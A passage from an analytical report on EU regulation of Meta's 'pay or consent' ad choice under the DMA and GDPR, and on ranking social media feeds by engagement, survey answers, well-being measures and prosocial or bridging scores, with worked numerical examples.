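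Privacy regulators were meanwhile rejecting Meta's other legal justifications for behavioural ads. In December 2022 the Irish authority, which supervises Meta because its EU headquarters are in Dublin, told it to stop treating these ads as part of its contract with users. In April 2023 Meta switched to citing "legitimate interests" as its justification. Norway's regulator considered that unlawful too and took the matter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national regulators. On 27 October 2023 the EDPB ordered a ban on both justifications throughout the European Economic Area.

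Three days later, Meta announced what became known as "pay or consent". Facebook and Instagram users could either agree to personalised ads or pay for an ad-free monthly subscription. The subscription at first cost €9.99 on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

The Commission opened a case under the DMA in March 2024, and on 23 April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million. It fined Apple the same day, under a different article. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* notes that these were the first decisions to find a gatekeeper in breach of the DMA.

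The Commission objected to pay or consent because users could not choose a service that used less of their data but was otherwise equivalent to the one with personalised ads, and because they could not freely consent to having their data combined. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* explains that the fine covered only March to November 2024 because Meta then added a free option with "less personalised ads". *How Will the EU DMA 'Pay or Consent' Decision Impact Meta's Business?*, from ICLE, a US law and economics research group, notes that the Commission still thought it "possible that Meta's non-compliance is ongoing".

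After small changes in June 2025 and more talks, Meta agreed to redesign the choice. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the European Commission called the new version the first such choice on Meta's networks. The less personalised option had already existed for a year, so the Commission evidently did not regard the earlier version as an effective choice.

### The choice since January 2026

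In its compliance report, Meta (2026) describes the new sequence of screens. Users first choose between paying for a subscription and using the service "free of charge with ads". Those who pick ads must click "Agree" on the next screen before they can choose between personalised and less personalised ads. Since March 2026, users have not been able to close the screens without choosing.

The subscription is now cheaper, at €5.99 a month on a computer or €7.99 on a phone, where Apple and Google take a share. A second linked account adds €4 a month on a computer or €5 on a phone. Anna would therefore pay €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year, to use Facebook and Instagram without ads on her phone.

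Separate choices govern the other services, and refusing costs more in some than in others:

- Users who keep Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp apart lose features that connect them, such as posting to two apps at once.
- Users who separate Messenger from Facebook have to open a new Messenger account. Their old conversations stay on Facebook, although Meta now lets them copy their contacts across once.
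- Users who keep their Facebook data out of Facebook's games can play only single-player ones.
- Users who keep it out of Facebook Dating can't use Dating at all.

Meta says it promises Dating users that they won't come across their Facebook friends there, and that it can't keep this promise without knowing who those friends are. In this case, combining data protects privacy. But consent is hardly free in the ordinary sense if refusing it means losing the service, and Article 5(2) has no exception for features that need the data.

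BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, examined Meta's new ads screens in March 2026. Its *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) acknowledges that Meta made one clear improvement by removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they had reached the less personalised option. BEUC believes most users of the old version stopped at that screen, but gives no figure.

BEUC's main complaint is that Meta still presents the important choice too late. A user who wants to avoid tracking may pay for a subscription on the first screen without learning that a free option with less tracking exists. Meta also appeared to preselect each person's previous setting, which for most people would be personalised ads. BEUC also objects that Meta describes only the benefits of personalised ads and mostly the drawbacks of less personalised ones. BEUC asked the Commission to impose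 daily or other periodic fines until Meta complies.

When the Commission published its annual report in May 2026, it was still planning to collect evidence on how people used the new screens. Meta had appealed against the €200 million fine in July 2025. By early December 2026, no judgment had been reported and the Commission had made no new decision on the screens.

Meta did lose a related GDPR case on 9 December 2026, when the General Court upheld the EDPB's October 2023 ban (press release, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, General Court of the European Union, 2026). The court held that personalised ads were not indispensable to Facebook or Instagram, that Meta had not shown it couldn't pursue its interests by less intrusive means, and that users could not reasonably have expected this use of their data. The ruling does not settle the DMA appeal, but it leaves consent as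 the only practical basis for Meta's behavioural ads in Europe, so the validity of that consent matters even more.

The court also agreed that ads based on location, or on how a person responds to ads, count as behavioural. When Meta launched less personalised ads in 2024, it said they would use both kinds of data, along with age, gender and what a person looks at in the current session. On the court's reading, Meta would need consent for those ads too.

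### Is consent free if refusing costs money?

Meta argues that a reasonably priced subscription should satisfy both the GDPR and the DMA, because the Court of Justice accepted an "appropriate fee" in 2023 and the DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as allowing dominant social media companies to offer a paid version to people who refuse consent. Meta adds that subscribers get the same Facebook and Instagram as everyone else, apart from the ads.

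The Commission answers that the DMA requires more than the GDPR. It says users must be able to choose a version that uses less data but is otherwise equivalent to the free one, and that a paid version is not equivalent. According to Gorecka's case comment, the Commission held that the lack of a truly equivalent alternative undermined the voluntariness of consent.

Meta complains of demands "that go beyond what is written in the law", and the text gives it some support. Article 5(2) requires a "specific choice" and valid consent, but does not mention a less personalised alternative. The requirement to offer one comes from recital 36, in the preamble that explains the law's purpose. EU judges use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles. The General Court will probably have to decide how much the recital adds to Article 5(2).

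In the Facebook experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people who saw no ads valued the service about as much as people who did. If Europeans feel the same way, few would pay the €156 annual subscription fee just to get rid of ads, and a subscriber who objects to the data use would be paying mostly to refuse it.

Users can now refuse full personalisation without paying, so the dispute has shifted to the quality of the free alternative. Meta calls the setting a "dimmer switch" that every user controls, but its screen warns people who choose less personalised ads that "Your browsing may be paused by ad breaks". BEUC replies that having less data does not oblige Meta to interrupt anyone, which is hard to dispute. Meta probably adds the breaks because advertisers pay less for ads they can't target precisely. A company can reasonably want to recover that income, but the breaks still make the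 feed worse for users.

BEUC's objections to wording and layout are plausible but harder to judge, because they depend on how people react to the screens and BEUC didn't run an experiment. It argues that Meta bears the burden of proof and has not shown that it tested the screens for neutrality. Meta could easily get the most useful evidence by varying the order, wording and default at random and measuring the share of users who choose each option.

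Other authorities are examining the phrase "free of charge". In September 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a company misleads consumers by calling a service free when it makes money from their data. National consumer authorities have a separate open case against Meta over its subscription model.

### Does training an AI model combine data?

A gatekeeper can also mix data from two services without building a profile of anyone. In May 2025 a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The association argued that putting both sets of posts into one training dataset breached point (b).

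The court refused the urgent application. It took "combining" to mean linking data about the same person from different services. Meta would put Anna's Facebook and Instagram posts into the same collection, but would not link them to each other as hers. The court's view was provisional because the application was urgent. The judges noted that there was no earlier case law on the question and that there had been no time to consult the Commission.

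Regulators have objected to this reading. The wording of point (b) supports them, since it refers to combining personal data from one service with personal data from another and doesn't say that both must concern the same person. The purpose of the law also supports them, because a rival can't assemble billions of posts from two social networks, whether or not Meta sorts them by author. But Meta describes Article 5(2) as a rule about building or enhancing a user's profile, and if that is right, an unsorted collection falls outside it.

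The answer matters for feeds and ads as well as chatbots, because a ranking model can apply patterns from some people's purchases to other people. Under the Cologne court's reading, a gatekeeper might be able to use such patterns from one service in another without asking for consent. Point (c) could still prohibit this, because it covers cross-use, which does not require data to be combined.

### The joint guidelines

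The DMA and the GDPR share a definition of consent, but the Commission enforces the DMA and national regulators enforce the GDPR. To avoid contradicting each other, the Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines in October 2025. According to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*, the guidelines explain how a gatekeeper can lawfully combine or cross-use personal data under Article 5(2) of the DMA, and cover app stores, moving data between services and messaging between different apps.

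Under the draft guidelines, in a passage quoted by BEUC, the version offered to people who refuse should not differ from the other version "in terms of performance, experience and conditions of access". A fee looks like a different condition of access, and ad breaks look like a different experience. If the final text keeps this wording, the choice Meta currently offers will be hard to defend before the regulators. But guidelines don't bind the courts, so Meta could still argue there that the authorities have misread the law.

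GRC Report's *Europe's Digital Rulebook Gets Its First Tune-Up* adds that the draft describes how the authorities should coordinate to avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct. The consultation closed on 4 December 2025. The European Commission (2026) reported broad support and expected to adopt a final version in the last quarter of 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

### The United States

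The United States has no equivalent federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which may include combining data from two services after promising to keep them separate. A company that discloses the combination in its privacy policy usually needs no separate permission.

Some states go further. California, for example, lets residents tell a business to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services. But the business can do both until a resident objects, whereas a gatekeeper in the EU has to get consent first. Since many people never change a default, that difference probably affects more users than the details of either law.

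### What the rule leaves alone

Article 5(2) controls where the data for a feed comes from, but not what the feed optimises. Suppose Anna, in the earlier example from Dublin, refuses to let Meta use data from outside Instagram, so that the tent and her hiking chat no longer influence her Instagram feed. The trail video's score would fall from 0.69 back to 0.24, and the recipe video would rank first again. Meta could still keep the same value model, so if a reply had ten times the weight of a like before she refused, it would have the same weight afterwards.

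Her choice about ads has even less effect on how her feed is ranked. Meta told the Commission that it still personalises posts for people who pay to avoid ads because, it said, the service would otherwise be worse. Subscribers' feeds can therefore still be ranked by predicted engagement.

A company with a single popular app has little data to combine. TikTok can learn a great deal from how long someone watches each video, and none of the four points stops it from using that record to rank videos in the app. The GDPR limits such use to some extent. BEUC cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schrems v Meta*, C-446/21, under which a platform may not use personal data for targeted ads without limits on the time period or type of data. That ruling also restricts only the data, so the platform still chooses the weights in its ranking system.

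The rule also applies when a company wants to use the data for the user's benefit. If Instagram wanted to use Anna's late-night activity on Facebook to show her calmer posts before bed, it would need the same consent as if it wanted to keep her scrolling. Once she had agreed, Article 5(2) would not stop Meta from changing the goal, although the GDPR might require it to ask her again for a new purpose. The EU regulates the ranking of feeds mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act.

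## Can a platform rank by what users say they value instead of what they click?

The value models described so far treat behaviour as a guide to what people want. If Anna watches a trail video to the end, the system predicts that she will watch another and moves similar videos up her feed. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. It can differ a great deal from her stated preference, which is what she would say she wanted if asked.

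### How more viewing can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare social media to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who eats nearly all of them may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who considers only how many chips were eaten will refill the bowl either way.

Their model gives each user two minds. An impulsive mind reacts to whatever is on the screen. A forward-looking mind decides whether to open the app at all, and the researchers count its preferences as what the person really wants. The user sees items one after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

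- v is the value of each item to her while she is still interested. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item sets off an urge to see one more. When it does, she carries on automatically, interested or not. The researchers call this "moreishness".

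On average, the number of items she sees, and her benefit compared with spending the time elsewhere, are:

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the items she sees while she is still interested. The terms with p cover the ones she sees afterwards on impulse, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Suppose that for Anna's video app v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75:

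| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

If p rose above 0.8, her benefit would be negative, so her forward-looking mind would stop her from opening the app. If a company made its videos steadily more moreish, her viewing would double and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

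Better videos can produce the same rise in viewing. With no moreishness, raising q from 0.75 to about 0.86 also takes Anna from 4 items to 7, but her benefit rises from 4 to 7 instead of falling to 1. The company can't tell from the length of her sessions whether the videos became better or more moreish.

Videos that are harder to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. If v = 2 + p, Anna's benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p increases to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.88. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

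Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not from chasing advertising revenue. They did not measure how common the problem is on any real platform. They also assume that the forward-looking mind's preferences are the ones that count. But Anna may sincerely plan to watch documentaries and still get more out of comedy, in which case her behaviour is a better guide than her plans.

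### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

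Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. They answered questions about each one, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers typically vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

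| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

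Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had picked, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because a company wants people to come back. Instead, readers reported more of every emotion the survey asked about, including both happiness and anger.

The researchers next built a feed from the participants' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

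But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in its effect on how readers felt about either side. This suggests that many people, if given a say over their feed, will choose to hear less from their opponents and won't mind still seeing others insult those opponents.

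The drawback may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke the ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, the researchers chose this rule themselves, and the readers had not asked for it.

Twenty tweets is also a small pool, and Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from the other political side if a platform searched thousands of posts for them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also measured only one moment, so it could not show how people would change what they post if a feed stopped rewarding anger.

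### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

A platform can ask a few users about a few posts and predict the remaining answers, since it can't ask every user about every post before deciding whether to show it. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call a question about a specific item an item-level survey. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms already used item-level surveys in this way.

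The platform first picks some views at random and shows a question next to the item. On Reels, Facebook's short videos, the question is "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Engineers then train a model to predict the answer from data about the person, the item and their history together. They run the model on every candidate post, including posts nobody has rated. Finally, they add the weighted prediction to the value model like any other term.

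In the example at the start of this report, post A scored 0.45 and post B scored 0.20, because readers were more likely to reply to post A. Suppose the survey model gives post A a 0.2 probability of being worth this user's time, and post B a 0.6 probability. If w is the weight on the survey prediction:

- Post A: 0.45 + 0.2w
- Post B: 0.20 + 0.6w

Post B starts 0.25 behind post A and gains 0.4 for each unit of weight, so it overtakes post A once w exceeds 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. With a weight of 1, post B scores 0.80 and post A scores 0.65. The engineers still have to choose w, and they can't work out from the survey answers how many likes an hour well spent is worth.

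Some designers use the prediction more cautiously. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system at Meta that gives a video a fixed bonus if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76 and a penalty if it is below 0.38. Videos in between keep their original scores, so that uncertain predictions don't change the ranking.

Random surveys give small groups of users much less influence than likes and "show less" buttons do, because the platform chooses whom to ask. A small minority of users press most of the buttons, and some press them strategically to push other people's posts up or down. Most of the platforms at the workshop also said that only a few per cent of users used any controls other than following accounts. *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta has since invited Facebook users to say in their own words what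 they would rather see.

### Missing, sparse and flattering answers

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 500 regular users and 500 occasional users watch a video. Of the regular users, 20 per cent answer the survey, and 80 per cent of those say the video was worth their time. Of the occasional users, 5 per cent answer, and 40 per cent of those say yes. The platform receives 125 answers, 90 of them favourable, and might conclude that 72 per cent of viewers found the video worth their time.

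The platform can correct for uneven response rates by weighting each answer by one divided by the response rate in that user's group. Each regular's answer then counts as 5 and each occasional user's as 20, and the share of favourable answers drops to 60 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, estimating each person's chance of responding from their age group, region, activity and time on the platform. They also asked about videos that people had skipped, because a survey shown only after completed videos would miss the ones people disliked.

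Weighting survey answers works only if, within each group, the people who don't answer have the same opinions as the people who do. If users close the survey because they are annoyed, data about their age and region won't reveal that.

A harder problem is that few users give answers. Likes give Facebook billions of examples to learn from, as Meta (2022) explained when it introduced buttons for showing more or less of a kind of post, but direct feedback gives it far fewer. One platform at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The predictions therefore accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Several platforms also found that the same model's performance varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

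A weak model tends to predict close to the average for every post. Suppose it gives posts A and B probabilities of 0.38 and 0.42, which are closer together than before. Post B now gains only 0.04 on A for each unit of weight, so w must exceed 6.25 for B to overtake A, ten times the earlier threshold. Engineers could set the weight that high, but this would amplify the model's errors as well as the differences it detects correctly.

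People also give answers that flatter themselves. Someone may say in a survey that a lecture was worth their time because they like to think of themselves as someone who watches lectures. Asking about other people is an old way around this problem, since it lets respondents be honest without admitting anything about themselves. Workshop participants had often found that asking users whether a post made them angry produced significantly different results from asking whether it would anger others.

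Politeness also makes answers less informative. Several participants said it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so that people who liked a video had to say how much they liked it.

This sensitivity gives the company considerable power over what its users appear to value. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting the posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its own measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but if staff chose the question for its results, the answers are weak evidence that users wanted the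 change.

### What happened when platforms tried it

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to call them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In another test, Facebook predicted which posts people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the "x" that hides a post, and added that prediction to the ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10 per cent less common. Cunningham and colleagues took these results from leaked internal documents.

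A company also wants to know whether people will use the platform less. Short-term use means activity over days or weeks, such as clicks and time spent. Retention means whether people choose to keep coming back, which companies measure by counting daily or monthly users, or visits. The two can move in opposite directions, as in three cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected:

| Change | Effect at first | Effect later |
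|---|---|---|
| YouTube began rewarding watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

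YouTube and Facebook based these changes on watch time and quality labels, not surveys. Quality labels give a video or link the same rating for every viewer. Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos would probably have looked like a mistake, and a useful survey signal could be rejected for the same reason.

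Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey prediction models was associated with better long-term retention. Some of their other surveys were not, and in early 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the survey model for Reels increased engagement, retention and satisfaction, and helped people find more specialised videos. Social Media Today added that the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, although other coverage gives a lower final figure. Meta presumably knows these interests only from survey answers, so the increase probably shows that its software now predicts those answers better, but it doesn't show how much better off viewers are.

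In a 14-day experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues, a survey-based ranking increased visits per user by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 0.06 per cent. People liked slightly more videos and skipped slightly fewer. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent, and taps on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. (The paper describes the same figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another.) A platform with billions of visits would gain many from a 0.03 per cent increase, but no individual user would notice it.

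Pinterest, an app for collecting images and ideas, has been the most vocal advocate of this approach. Social Media Today reported a warning from its chief executive, Bill Ready, that ranking purely by engagement can promote the "car crash we can't look away from". Pinterest published a guide urging other companies to follow its example. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* lists the guide's two main alternatives to engagement signals, which are in-app surveys and quality labels that mostly come from people rating content by hand.

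### The case for engagement

Engagement has stayed central to ranking partly because it keeps people coming back, as *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues, and experiments support this. When Facebook and Instagram gave random groups a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than other users. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used quality measures and many other adjustments, so ranking by engagement explains only part of the difference.

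What people say about feeds can also be a poor guide. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Yet research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 per cent of its users had turned off the algorithmic feed. Some of the others may never have noticed the option. But the heaviest users, who presumably know these feeds best, preferred the algorithm by 44 per cent to 38 in YouGov's poll.

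Some kinds of engagement also reflect more thought than others. Workshop participants found that long comments, bookmarks and follows were better signs that someone would return than quick reactions. A platform could move closer to its users' considered preferences by giving these actions more weight, without asking them anything. Participants in Milli's study also, on the whole, slightly preferred what the engagement ranking gave them.

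None of this settles whether users benefit, because people who spend less time on a platform could be better or worse off. If Anna's viewing drops from 7 items to 4, she may have lost something she enjoyed. But in the model of inconsistent preferences, the same drop would quadruple her benefit if it came from moreishness falling from 0.75 to 0.

### Better surveys, same goal?

Retention is more informative than time spent. In Kleinberg's model, the forward-looking mind decides whether to open the app, so every visit shows that Anna expects to gain something from it. But she would open it whether her expected benefit was 4 or 1, so a company can't tell from her return visits alone how much she expects to gain. On a real platform, she may also return because her friends are there, or out of a habit she would like to break.

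A company can therefore add surveys to its ranking formula and still keep only the surveys that increase visits. Bakhshi and colleagues show how that choice can work. Between December 2024 and January 2025, in 18 countries, they tested three questions about videos. One asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, another how well it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day:

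| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and user data only | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "match your interests" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, and Meta built its new ranking signal on that question. This result is unsurprising, because the question asks users to predict the same behaviour the company was trying to predict. A company that judged surveys by next-day visits would drop the "worth your time" question, even though that question comes closest to asking what users value.

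The interests of users and the company partly overlap. People who said they would return for a type of video also tended to say it was worth their time, with a correlation of 0.63, and the new ranking increased visits while reducing complaints. The researchers conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility. But their evidence covers cases where users and the company want the same thing, so it can't show what Meta would do with a survey signal that made people more satisfied but less frequent visitors. The researchers also say that two weeks of data can't establish long-run value to users.

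Platforms often tie staff performance reviews to engagement, according to *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University. This gives staff an incentive to favour visits and clicks. The group wants platforms to publish the weights in their value models, their measures of long-term value to users, and the targets they use to judge feed design teams. Outsiders could use those targets to see whether anyone at the company gains from a higher survey score if visits stay flat.

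### Well-being as a target

A more ambitious platform might aim to improve people's lives rather than show them posts they approve of. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reports that Facebook added measures of "well-being" to its system in 2017. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list well-being among the values a recommender system might serve, along with related ones such as mental health, personal growth and a sense of belonging. They use the word as an umbrella term for many measures, so an engineer has to choose among them before ranking anything. They also point out that values work on different timescales, since entertaining posts may satisfy someone now, while informative ones may do them more good later.

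Large changes to a feed have had little effect on broad measures such as well-being. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between them and a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts made people 2 per cent less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but had no effect on overall well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually shift such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

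Leaving a platform altogether does little more. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who gave up one of the two apps for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who gave it up for only the first of those weeks. Relative to the one-week group, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram for six weeks.

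The effect of a single post on well-being is too small for anyone to measure. Suppose a Facebook user would have seen 100 posts a day during the extra five weeks, or 3,500 in all. Spread evenly across those posts, an effect of 0.060 SD is about 0.000017 SD per post. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group to reliably detect an effect of d SD. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD therefore takes about 6,400 people per group, which a large platform can easily manage. Detecting the effect of the average post would take about 54 billion per group, several times the world's population.

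The things users see won't all affect their happiness equally. One cruel message may matter more than a thousand holiday photos, but a platform doesn't know in advance which message that will be. It can't find out simply by asking users, because they can say whether a video was worth their time but not whether it made them happier by the end of the year.

One way around this is to look for patterns across whole feeds. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* announced a study of this kind, which researchers from six universities designed with Meta staff. They planned to ask paid volunteers on Facebook the same questions repeatedly over three months, about experiences such as spending time with friends online and getting good advice. They would then model how the answers depended on the topics and sources in each person's feed, and repeat the experiment with posts chosen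 to produce better answers.

The researchers expected doubts about their independence, since Meta was paying for much of the work. According to WIRED, none of the outside researchers took money from Meta, and the contract guaranteed that they could publish the results and, if anyone halted the project, say why. The study is the most direct test of ranking for long-term feedback on a major platform, but the researchers had not yet run it when they announced it, and they do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

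Narrower goals have been easier to meet. One platform at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it very difficult to raise general well-being. Averages can also hide larger effects on some people, since a 1 per cent change across all users could be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. In exploratory results from Allcott and colleagues, women under 25 accounted for the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for the benefit of leaving Facebook. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Researchers have proposed changing YouTube's recommendations to reduce the "unhealthy" videos seen by the 5 per cent of users who watch the most of them, instead of the amount seen by the average viewer.

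## Can a platform rank for the good of society?

Survey answers show how well a post suits the person reading it, but posts also affect how people treat each other. A feed ranked by such answers, like the one Milli and colleagues tested, could satisfy each reader and still leave opposing sides angrier with each other.

"The good of society" is too broad to measure, so most researchers in this field instead measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. They usually use a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which 0 means very cold, 50 neutral and 100 very warm. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 35 has a gap of 45 degrees.

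To reduce that gap by ranking, an engineer needs a score for each post, which can be based on the post's words or on who approves of it.

### Scoring the words

Language models can now rate posts for traits that only human readers could judge reliably before. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ranking objectives. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, applied the idea to live feeds on X. Their software picks out the political posts and asks a language model to check each one for eight traits:

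- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep a social distance from opponents
- a biased reading of politicised facts

A post gets one point for each trait, and the software treats a post with four or more points as hostile.

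Other classifiers look for good qualities. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a model on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments so that it could recognise compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar traits. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, combined these with Jigsaw's scores for bad traits:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging here is the average of the good traits. Toxicity covers insults and similar attacks, and persuasion appears to cover rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. Suppose a post about a new tax scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, while an angrier post scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. Their totals are 0.45 and −0.25, so the calmer post ranks first even if the angrier one would attract more replies.

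A classifier may not measure what its name suggests. Stray and colleagues dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly picked out long comments, and dropped profanity and flirtation classifiers because they flagged too many constructive posts.

An engineer can also state the goal in an instruction to a language model instead of using separate scores. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave three language models the last ten YouTube videos a person had watched and the 30 that YouTube suggested next. One instruction was to rank the suggestions only by how well they matched the person's viewing. The other was to also favour a wider range of topics and views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

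With the first instruction, the models matched people's interests better than YouTube did but narrowed the range of political views near the top of the ranking. Two of the three also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. The second instruction greatly reduced this with all three models. They then matched people's interests somewhat less well than with the first instruction, but still better than YouTube did.

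The tests used 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 Americans, and nobody saw the new lists. The labels were also rough. Human judges agreed with the software on only 62 per cent of the videos it marked as conspiratorial or extreme.

### Counting approval on both sides

Bridging, in its original sense, ignores the words and looks only at whether people on different sides approve.

Two platforms for public consultation score comments by different rules, which can rank the same comments differently. On Polis, which informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing, people vote on each other's comments, and the software groups people who vote similarly. It scores each comment by multiplying its approval rates in all the groups. On Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, organisers usually fix the groups in advance, and a comment's score is its lowest approval rate in any group.

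Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that the two rules can disagree. Take 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and two comments that 60 people approve of:

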